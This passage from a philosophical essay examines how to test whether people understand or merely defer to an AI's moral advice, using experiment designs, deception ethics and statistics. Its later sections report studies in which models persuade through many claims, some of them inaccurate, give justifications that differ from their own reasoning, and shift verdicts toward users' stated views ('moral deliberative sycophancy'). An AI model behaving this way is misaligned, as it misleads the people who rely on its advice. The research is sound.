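A person can also accept a verdict on trust and find her reasons afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example of a belief whose basis shifts. Someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. Later she sees that this is a bad inference, but by then she also believes that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet. She has believed throughout that Neruda was a great poet, but she now believes it because of the prize.

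If an endorser went through a change like this before the withdrawal, the test would give the right answer, because it measures what her acceptance rests on now, which may not be what first produced it.

A late change is a bigger problem if the withdrawal itself causes it. Hearing about the coin might make Eleanor look closely at the argument for the first time and decide that it is rather good. She would then stay at 70 and look like Leo, although she had been relying on the AI a minute earlier. Asking for a new answer right away leaves less time for this. The verdict-only group can also help, because its members have no argument from the AI to fall back on. If they too keep their answers after hearing about the coin, people are probably supplying their own reasons or persevering.

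### Honest ways to withdraw a support

The first message is a lie if no coin was tossed. Researchers can avoid the lie by having the AI write a case for each verdict and tossing a coin for each participant to decide which case to show. Half of the participants then read that selling is permitted, so the study needs a second argument, a second answer key and about twice as many people. Correcting the story is less of a problem because the seller and the uncle are fictional.

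Using a real coin still leaves some deception, because participants will assume that the AI reached its verdict by considering the case, and the experiment depends on that assumption. Researchers can limit themselves to saying that an AI wrote the text, and can ask participants beforehand to accept that they won't learn everything until the end. An ethics committee might still object.

The most honest method is to ask people, "If you learned that a coin had decided the verdict, what would you think?" But they may predict their own reactions badly, like the people who underestimated how much ChatGPT influenced their verdicts about sacrificing one life to save five.

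Researchers also have to undo a study's effects on participants, and belief perseverance makes that harder. In the 1975 experiments, false impressions remained after an ordinary debriefing about the fixed results. A fuller debriefing, which explained perseverance itself, generally removed people's false beliefs about their own abilities, according to Ross and colleagues. Nobody seems to have checked whether it works as well for moral verdicts. The fuller debriefing should come after the last question, since an earlier warning about perseverance would reveal which way people were expected to change their answers. It is also safer to use a question about a second-hand laptop than one about whether to stop a relative's medical treatment.

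### One withdrawal each, or both

Nobody could put Gwen and Leo through both withdrawals as cleanly as the table suggests. Once Gwen knows about the coin, researchers can't restore her trust in the AI. She may doubt whatever they tell her next, or stick to her last answer to seem consistent.

Random assignment avoids this. One group of endorsers loses the source, another loses the premise, another loses both and the last loses nothing. Everyone gives only one new answer, so no withdrawal can affect another. But researchers learn only the average fall in each group. If half of the endorsers were like Gwen and half like Leo, the average would fall by 9.5 points when the source was withdrawn and 10.5 when the premise was. A sample in which everybody relied equally on trust and reasons would produce nearly the same averages. The spread of the answers might distinguish the two samples, since falls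 of 3 and 16 should form two clusters and falls of 10 only one. However, answers on a slider vary so much that the clusters could easily overlap.

Seeing an individual's pattern requires testing the same person twice, and using two dilemmas makes this less clumsy. Each participant reads the AI's advice on both. Researchers then withdraw the premise in one and the source in the other, in random order. They can compare the groups on the first withdrawal alone and treat the pairs of answers as a rougher guide to individuals. The most useful pairs will come from people who had the premise withdrawn first, because they probably still trusted the AI when they heard about the coin. Even then, someone might defer to the AI about a promise to an uncle and think for herself about a friend's birthday party.

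### Trusting the AI about facts

A large fall in someone's acceptance when the source is removed doesn't always mean that they deferred about morality. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, describe Poppy, who thinks it wrong to eat fish solely because of the pain it causes them. A reliable source then tells her that experts now agree fish don't feel pain. She should clearly abandon her verdict, and Lee and colleagues think doing so hardly compromises her autonomy. She has taken a fact from someone else and worked out for herself what follows.

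Now suppose Poppy had first learned about the pain from an AI. If she heard that the AI had written its text to support whichever verdict a coin toss picked, she would have no reason to believe what it said about fish, and her confidence might fall by 17 points. Her confidence would fall about as far if she still trusted the AI but learned from it that fish feel nothing. This pattern matches the second row of the table of mixed patterns, but it doesn't show that she trusted the AI's moral judgment.

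To settle the matter, researchers can withdraw the source and then tell Poppy that marine biologists have confirmed that fish feel pain. If she relied on the AI only for the biology, her confidence should return to nearly 70. Confidence would stay low in someone who had also trusted the AI to say whether the pain makes eating fish wrong. The laptop example avoids the problem because its facts come from the researchers' story, not the AI.

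Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, similarly distinguishes guidance from obedience. Two cars are coming back from a camping trip, and everyone's phone is dead, so one driver follows the other into town. She doesn't know the reason for any particular turn. But if the first car runs a red light, she has to decide whether to follow, and she can't excuse herself by saying she was only following. Nguyen calls this guidance, whereas a soldier who carries out an order without asking whether it is permissible is obeying.

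Nguyen admits that he can't say exactly where moral content begins, and researchers will have the same difficulty. "Fish feel pain" is a factual claim, but "the remark was disrespectful" both describes what somebody said and condemns it. A person who accepts the second claim from an AI has taken some of the moral judgment on trust along with the fact. The claims an AI supplies in an experiment should therefore be as purely factual as possible.

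### Using the AI as a check

People can also use an adviser's opinion to check their own thinking. Lee and colleagues distinguish testimony's first-order role, which is to give someone a basis for forming a judgment, from its higher-order role as evidence about whether she responded well to the evidence she already had. They imagine a diner who quickly works out that her share of a bill is £17.88, then hears that the nine others at the table all got £17.99. It would be strange if she lost no confidence in her arithmetic.

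Nguyen argues that moral opinions can play this second role without loss of autonomy. He compares it with mathematics homework. A student who must do her own work can't copy a classmate's answer, but she can compare answers and look for a mistake if they differ. Similarly, a meat-eater may find that a thoughtful friend believes eating meat is wrong. Her argument doesn't persuade him and he doesn't adopt her view, but he becomes less sure of his own. He has learned that his reasoning may be unreliable, which Nguyen says is not a moral claim. He could have learned the same thing by discovering that he had been on drugs when he formed his opinion.

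Suppose Hannah thinks about the laptop before the AI answers, decides that the seller owes it to the uncle, and puts her confidence at 62. The AI agrees, and she goes up to 70. When she hears about the coin, she drops back to 62. She loses the 8 points she gained from the AI's agreement but keeps the verdict she reached by herself. In the laptop experiment, she would be among the people who held the verdict from the start, and cases like hers are one reason to follow that group too.

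A stricter critic would say that even those 8 points were a mistake. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, calls this view "moral self-containment". On this view, other people may offer us arguments, but once we have reconsidered the question, their mere agreement or disagreement should count for nothing. Nguyen thinks this ignores how easily we make mistakes, including when we check our own work. Lee and colleagues, more tentatively, think that someone who objects to forming moral beliefs on another's word might well object to changing one's confidence on it too, but they doubt that the usual worries about autonomy or understanding apply to changes in confidence.

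Agreement with an AI means less when the AI has supplied the argument as well as the verdict. Lee and colleagues mention Thomas Kelly's point that extra opinions mean little unless they are independent. Hannah reached her verdict before she heard the AI's, so its agreement was a real check. It would have been much weaker evidence if she had taken her reasoning from the AI.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

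Philosophers also disagree about how much of her own reasoning a person should keep when her adviser is better than she is. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines what he calls "AI Preemptionism", the view that a reliable AI's answer should replace the user's reasons. He names it after a view about human authorities that Linda Zagzebski has defended.

The main argument for replacement is based on track records. Suppose an AI gets 90 per cent of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right, a user gets 70 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 per cent of the questions, with the AI right on 27 per cent and the user right on 7 per cent. If she can't tell which of them is right in a given disagreement, she will do best by always siding with the AI. Giving any weight to her own reasons can only lead her to abandon some correct answers.

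Lange thinks the standard objections to this view are even stronger when the authority is an AI. An authority may have missed something the user knows, but she may assume that an AI with an impressive record has already considered everything. People who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to notice that it is bad, and AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them. Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict can also leave a person with nothing to reason from. For example, a doctor may set aside her own diagnosis, and her reasons for it, for the output of an opaque system that gives her no reasons.

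His alternative is to add the AI's answer to one's own reasons. The user should normally defer to an AI with a proven record, but should hold back if the question lies outside the area where people have tested it, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider. This last condition is a good reply to the track-record argument, because such a reason may be evidence that this disagreement is one of the 7 per cent.

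But when none of these conditions holds, Lange says the user defers. She then seems to use her own reasons for little except noticing when something is wrong, so in ordinary cases his view is closer to replacement than the word "add" suggests. He also thinks that few current AI systems meet his standard, and that specialised tools, such as those that read medical scans, come closest. It would be harder to show that a moral adviser was right 90 per cent of the time, because people disagree about the answers.

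The dispute is about what a person ought to believe, so resolving it wouldn't show whether she understands. If a chatbot were far better than Gwen at moral questions, a defender of replacement would approve of her falling 16 points when she learned that it hadn't judged the case, but her acceptance would still be deferential. On Lange's view, someone can give weight to both the AI and her own reasons without being confused about why she agrees.

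### Which mixtures count as understanding-based

We can reasonably count acceptance as based on understanding if the person grasps the reasons and they would be enough for her to keep the verdict without the AI's moral authority. Leo qualifies, provided he also did well on the other tests. So do Poppy, who depended on the AI for the biology but not for the moral step, and Hannah, who would have called the sale wrong whatever the AI said. A person also qualifies if the reasons alone would be enough for her, even if trust in the AI alone would be too.

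Gwen doesn't qualify, however well she explains the argument. The person who falls 10 points after either withdrawal is harder to classify. At 60 she still leans towards the verdict, so researchers should ask her again whether selling is wrong, permitted or unclear. If she says "wrong", her reasons are enough for her to accept the verdict. If she now says "not sure", she also needed the AI's word, so she was partly deferring.

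Boyd would probably find this rule too strict. He thinks the girl whose mother told her not to hit her brother understood why hitting him was wrong, though she still depended on her mother. Under the rule, her acceptance rested partly on her mother's word, even if she also understood the reason.

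## What the results show about the people and about the AI

By the end of the laptop experiment, researchers may have four results for each endorser: an explanation, verdicts on new cases, replies to objections, and new answers after a withdrawal. It would be a mistake to add these up and conclude that everyone above some mark understood the argument, as four invented endorsers show. Leo relied mostly on the promise and Gwen mostly on the AI, Martin answered objections by citing the AI, and Rosa, a new example, understands more than she can put into words.

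| | Explanation (out of 4) | New cases (−1 to 1) | Objections (out of 4) | Share of rise lost without the source | Share of rise lost without the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leo** | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 15% | 90% |
| **Gwen** | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 80% | 15% |
| **Rosa** | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 10% | 85% |
| **Martin** | 3 | 0.00 | 1 | 90% | 10% |

Suppose the pass marks are 3 for the explanation, 0.5 for the new cases and 3 for the objections. To pass the withdrawal test, a person must lose less than half of her rise when the source is withdrawn and more than half when the premise is withdrawn. Leo then passes all four tests, Gwen three, Rosa two and Martin one. If researchers required three passes, they would accept Gwen, who defers to the AI, and reject Rosa, who doesn't.

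### Why one pass mark misleads

The first three tests measure grasp and the fourth measures basis. A high score on grasp can't make up for a low score on basis, or the reverse. But a high score on one test of grasp can partly make up for a low score on another, because a person may be bad at explaining or arguing and still understand what the reasons imply.

Under a better rule, an endorser would show grasp if she passes the withdrawal test and also does well on either the new cases or both the explanation and the objections. Leo and Rosa meet this rule, but Gwen and Martin don't. Hills would object to counting Rosa, because Hills thinks understanding requires the ability to explain, so researchers should report their results both with and without people like Rosa.

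Simpler rules make more mistakes. Suppose each of the four tests passes 90 per cent of the people whose acceptance rests on understanding and wrongly passes 20 per cent of everyone else, and that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. A rule that required four passes would accept only 66 per cent of the first group. A rule that required just one pass would accept 59 per cent of the second.

### Correcting for the tests' mistakes

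Even a good rule will misclassify some people, so the share who pass can differ from the share who accepted the verdict because they understood it. Suppose researchers apply their rule to 200 people who accepted the verdict after reading the argument, and 80 of them, or 40 per cent, pass. If the rule passes 80 per cent of the people who accepted the verdict because they understood it, and correctly fails 75 per cent of the rest, then the true share is about 27 per cent.

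If none of the 200 had understanding-based acceptance, 50 would still pass by mistake. If all of them had it, 160 would pass. The actual figure of 80 is 30 above the minimum, out of a possible 110, which is about 27 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

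So about 55 of the 200 accepted the verdict because they understood the reasons for it:

| | Acceptance rests on understanding | Acceptance rests on something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| **Fail** | 11 | 109 | 120 |
| **Total** | 55 | 145 | 200 |

The correction improves the estimate for the group but doesn't identify which of the 80 passed by mistake. Someone who passes has only a 55 per cent chance of being like Leo, and someone who fails has a 9 per cent chance, so in this example we learn more about a person from a fail than from a pass.

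The estimate of 55 people is also rough. With 200 endorsers, the margin of error on the 40 per cent is about 7 points either way, and the correction widens it to 12 points, so the true number could be from about 30 to 80. The assumed error rates matter just as much. If the rule correctly failed 65 per cent of the other endorsers instead of 75, the estimate would fall to 22 people, and if it failed 85 per cent, the estimate would rise to 77.

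Researchers can't look up these error rates, and they have no perfect test of understanding to compare their own tests with. The experiments on AI moral advice by Landes, Krügel, Tamura, Teng and their colleagues don't supply the rates either, because no experiment gave the same people all four tests.

Researchers could estimate these two figures by testing people whose basis for accepting the verdict is fairly clear. They could show a separate group the laptop argument on an unsigned page, next to an equally long argument for the opposite verdict, and ask which verdict they accept. People who choose the AI's verdict at this stage can't be deferring to the AI, because nobody has mentioned one. Researchers then reveal that a highly rated AI wrote the laptop argument and stands by it. Some people who had rejected its verdict will now accept it, and most of them are presumably deferring, as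 Colin does. Those who accepted the verdict from the start and those who switched to it then take the tests. The share of the early accepters who pass estimates the 80 per cent, and the share of the switchers who fail estimates the 75.

This isn't perfect either. Someone in the first set may have liked the prose, and someone in the second may have changed her mind because she reread the argument. Both sets also leave out people who rely on both trust and reasons. These people are the hardest to classify, so leaving them out would probably make the rates look better than they should.

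Statisticians can also estimate error rates from how often several tests disagree, without knowing who understands the verdict and who is deferring. The simplest methods assume that the tests' errors are unrelated. That is doubtful here, because being good with words helps people with both the explanation and the objections.

### What an endorsement is worth

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its verdict. These people's agreement is evidence that the AI's argument is sound only to the extent that people accept sound arguments more readily than unsound ones.

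Suppose people who follow the reasons accept 70 per cent of sound arguments and 35 per cent of unsound ones. They are then twice as likely to accept an argument if it is sound, so each independent endorsement doubles the odds that it is. If the odds start even, one endorsement raises them to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, and three raise them to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

People who accept 70 per cent of both right and wrong verdicts provide no evidence that a verdict is right, so even a thousand acceptances from them would not change the odds. The same is true of Eleanor if she hears only from the AI and can't tell when it is wrong. Counting the 145 other endorsers along with the 55 who understand would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

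A researcher who counts only endorsers misses the evidence from refusals. People who follow the reasons reject 30 per cent of sound arguments and 65 per cent of unsound ones, so each refusal cuts the odds that the argument is sound by slightly more than half. If five such people accept an argument and five reject it, the odds fall from even to about 2 to 3. An even split is therefore slight evidence against the argument, since we would expect seven out of ten to accept a sound one.

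The evidence is also more about the AI's argument than its verdict. If most people see that the argument is bad, that doesn't show the verdict is false, because selling to the online buyer could be wrong for some other reason.

### Endorsers who heard the same argument

On these figures, ten independent endorsements would raise even odds to more than 1,000 to 1. But ten people who read the same argument aren't independent, because if one of them misses a flaw, the others are likely to miss it too.

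Suppose half of unsound arguments have obvious flaws, and nobody who follows the reasons accepts them. The other half have flaws so well hidden that 70 per cent of people accept them, the same share that would accept a sound argument. People then accept 35 per cent of unsound arguments overall, as before.

The first endorsement still doubles the odds that the argument is sound, to 2 to 1, because it rules out an obvious flaw. Further endorsements don't change the odds. Once we know that any flaw must be well hidden, each new person has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the argument whether or not it is sound.

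Real flaws vary more than this, so a second or third endorsement would usually add something. But each new endorsement adds less than the last, and the drop is steeper when the endorsers resemble each other. If they all grew up in places where people treat promises to family as sacred, they might all fail to question how strong the uncle's claim is.

Researchers would learn more from people who are likely to notice different flaws. They could recruit people from different moral traditions, or pay some participants to find a mistake. They could also ask people to judge the case before they see any argument, since someone who reaches the verdict by herself can't have copied the AI's mistake. Even these people may share assumptions with each other, and with the people whose writing the AI learned from.

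### Persuasive arguments that may be bad

The 35 per cent figure is invented, and a very persuasive AI could push it up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on text conversations in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the questions themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

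The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

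If people were equally bad at judging moral arguments, the 35 per cent would be close to 70, and their agreement would be worth almost nothing. But nobody can check 37 facts in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. Readers of the laptop argument don't have to check any, because the facts come from the researchers' story and they only have to decide whether the conclusion follows. The result matters more for arguments like the one about whether fish feel pain. A person can understand why pain would make it wrong to eat fish and still have no idea whether the AI has made up the biology.

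Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell why the number of claims mattered. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer list may give each person a better chance of finding the one argument that persuades her. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That last explanation is close to deference, because these people are judging the arguments by how many there are rather than how good they are.

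The persuasion mostly wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People may still have understood the arguments at the time, then forgotten them or heard good replies.

People's high ratings of AI moral advice are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In the experiment by Dillion and colleagues, raters scored GPT-4o's advice higher than Kwame Anthony Appiah's but didn't find it more nuanced, The Decoder reports. The model also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could partly explain its higher ratings.

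In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that its advice would read like his. They also asked academics and clergy with expertise in ethics to judge the advice, in case ordinary readers were missing subtle flaws. When participants had to choose between two unlabelled pieces of advice, they picked the AI's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 experts made these choices, too few to distinguish their preference from an even split.

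So the ratings don't seem to depend entirely on style or on naive readers. But Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and advice can be useful even if the argument for it is poor. They also compared only two sources of advice, Appiah and GPT-4. To find out how often people accept unsound arguments, researchers would have to include some on purpose.

In the laptop case, the flawed argument could be that the uncle would probably understand, so he has released the seller from his promise, so the seller may take the $300. This confuses expecting forgiveness with being released, a mistake people can recognise whatever they think about promises. Researchers should use flaws in logic or plainly false premises, because otherwise they would mark people down for disagreeing with them about morality. If 60 per cent of readers accepted the flawed argument and 70 per cent accepted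 a sound one, each endorsement would multiply the odds that an argument is sound by only about 1.2.

What people believe about the source may also affect their agreement. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with justifications they thought a person had written, regardless of who had written them. They may have been favouring humans, or they may have guessed that a person wrote the justifications they agreed with.

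### The reasons an AI gives and the way it decides

Suppose the laptop argument is sound and many independent people accept it because they understand it. Their agreement is good evidence for the argument, but weaker evidence of the AI's good judgment. The AI may have reached its verdict in some other way and then produced a good argument for it, as people did in the clipboard experiment.

AI researchers have begun to separate these two things. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) adopts a distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Ruth and Eleanor differ in much the same way.

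Henselmans and colleagues gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. They compared the reasoning a model generated before its verdict with the justification it then gave the reader. One of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also classified the main type of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. For the eight models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning and the justification used the same main type of argument on 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas. Appeals to consequences were the main argument in about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts and 16 per cent of the justifications.

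Some of these mismatches may be classifier errors. If the classifier mislabelled one text in ten, it could produce mismatches on nearly a fifth of the dilemmas even if the arguments were always the same. But random errors wouldn't easily explain why appeals to consequences doubled. Even the reasoning text may not show what produced the verdict, and for two of the models the researchers had only a summary of it.

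The models also defended their arguments well when the researchers asked critical questions. A good defence therefore can't show that an AI decided for the reasons it gives, just as Colin's good answers to objections can't show why he accepted the verdict.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models practise "moral ventriloquism", using the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning behind it. They had 13 models respond to six dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. AI judges then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges put 86 per cent of the responses in the top two stages. Kasat and colleagues give the human figure as about 20 per cent. Some models gave high-stage justifications for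 choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and a person at any stage might defend either choice, so it is unclear how a choice alone can belong to a lower stage. The models' justifications and choices were also broadly consistent. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown what causes the pattern, and they didn't check the AI judges' ratings against human ones.

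A more direct approach is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) did this in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models. In each, a simulated user described a dilemma and gave one reason for an action and one against it. Remarks about the weather did not affect the models' recommendations, but reversing the order of the two reasons switched them in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the reasons came in separate messages, the recommendation tended to match whichever came last.

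Three of the four models also moved towards the view that the user had expressed at the start. The average shift was small, at most 6.5 per cent of the scale, but some shifts were much larger. The models were also more likely to use language that justified what the user already wanted to do. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy", because both the verdict and the reasons adapt to the user. If a woman tells a chatbot that she is inclined to keep a promise, and then finds its argument for keeping it convincing, that argument may partly reflect the view she gave it.

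A sound argument for keeping the promise still gives Leo a good reason to keep it, even if the AI would have argued the other way had he mentioned the $300 last. But then we can't infer from his agreement that the AI will be right about the next case, because it might give the next person an equally convincing argument for the wrong verdict.

Researchers can test the AI much as they test the endorsers. They can tell it that the seller never promised the laptop and see whether it still condemns the sale. They can also change the order of the facts, or have the user favor one side or the other, and repeat each version many times. If the verdict depends on the promise and not on the order of the facts or the user's leaning, that is evidence about the AI's judgment that no endorser could have provided.

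Such tests still give the AI a lot of help. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications. By their assessment, only one paper made a system find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. The others mostly used prepared cases that already highlighted what mattered, as the laptop dilemma does. People may rightly endorse an AI's argument about the promise, but that doesn't show that the AI would notice a promise in the middle of a long email about something else.

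### Verdicts whose reasons people can't follow

An AI might one day judge moral questions better than people do. Suppose such an AI advises hospitals on who should receive scarce kidneys, and its argument for a new rule depends on the balance of thousands of small effects on patients, donors and families. Nobody could reconstruct the argument or say which premise, if false, would defeat it. Everyone who accepted the rule would fail the tests of understanding, and a hospital that followed only advice its staff understood would reject the AI's best verdicts.

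This is a good objection to using the tests to filter verdicts. People's failure to understand an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and a hospital may have other grounds for trusting it. The tests show only whether people's agreement provides a separate check on the AI. If it doesn't, the hospital has to find evidence elsewhere or proceed without it.

People who can't follow a whole argument may be able to check it if it is broken into steps. One group could examine a claim about how long transplanted kidneys last, and another could judge whether it is fair to take a patient's age into account. But if checkers are right about each step 97 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they have only a 54 per cent chance of being right about every step in a twenty-step argument. The AI might also choose the steps in a way that hides the weak one. And some moral verdicts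 depend on weighing many considerations together, which nobody can check by looking at each one alone.

Even if the checking works, it may leave nobody understanding the verdict. Each person understands her own step and takes the rest on trust, so at best the group understands the whole rule.

A related proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Studies have found that such debates help identify the correct answer on reading comprehension, mathematics and coding tasks, though some of these studies used weaker AI models in place of the human judge. Researchers can check whether the method works on these tasks because they know the correct answers, but as Henselmans and colleagues point out, they have no such answer to check against on contested moral questions.

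**Relying on the AI's record.** The hospital could test the AI on moral questions that people can judge, and trust it on harder ones if it does well. People often come to trust experts this way, but the method assumes that skill on the easier questions carries over to the harder ones. The AI would also be marked down wherever its judgement was better than its examiners'.

Suppose a panel of people gets 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no moral questions right, and an AI gets 98 per cent right, with unrelated mistakes. The AI will agree with the panel on about 88 per cent of the questions, so the panel, marking by its own answers, will think the AI is right only 88 per cent of the time. An AI that copied the panel would score 100 per cent, although it would be right only 90 per cent of the time. To tell the better AI from the worse one, the panel has to reconsider the questions on which it disagrees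 with the AI. It would then have to hear the AI's arguments without simply giving in to them.

A panel whose members agree may also be hard to find. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical ethics from a professional ethicist's answers. It needed one definite answer to each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, principles and whole ethical theories, so an AI's record might be good by one ethicist's judgment and poor by another's.

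People could also admit that they are following the AI without understanding it. In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) give a case in which this seems sensible. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island whose inhabitants are at war. She has to make life-and-death decisions, such as whether to shoot a stranger who may mean her harm, and has no time to think them through. She can take either a device that displays a moral expert's beliefs on her glasses or a pill that speeds up her own moral reasoning. The pill would give her only the beliefs she would have reached with more time, and the expert's are more likely to be true. If Gillian wants to do what is right, it is hard to see why she should choose the pill.

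Reisner and Van Weelden can stipulate that Gillian knows how reliable the expert is. A hospital would have to establish how reliable its AI is, which raises the problems with records again. Gillian also has two expert devices, each containing a different expert's beliefs, and no reason to prefer either. If they disagree about the stranger, the policy of deferring doesn't determine what she should do.

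Open deference also removes a safeguard. If a later version of the kidney system made worse judgments, staff who accepted its rules on trust would agree with it just as often. The hospital would need another way to notice the decline, such as auditing outcomes or comparing the system with one built by someone else. The hospital could still reasonably decide that following the AI was best for its patients, but it should give the AI's record as its reason and not cite its staff's agreement as a second one.
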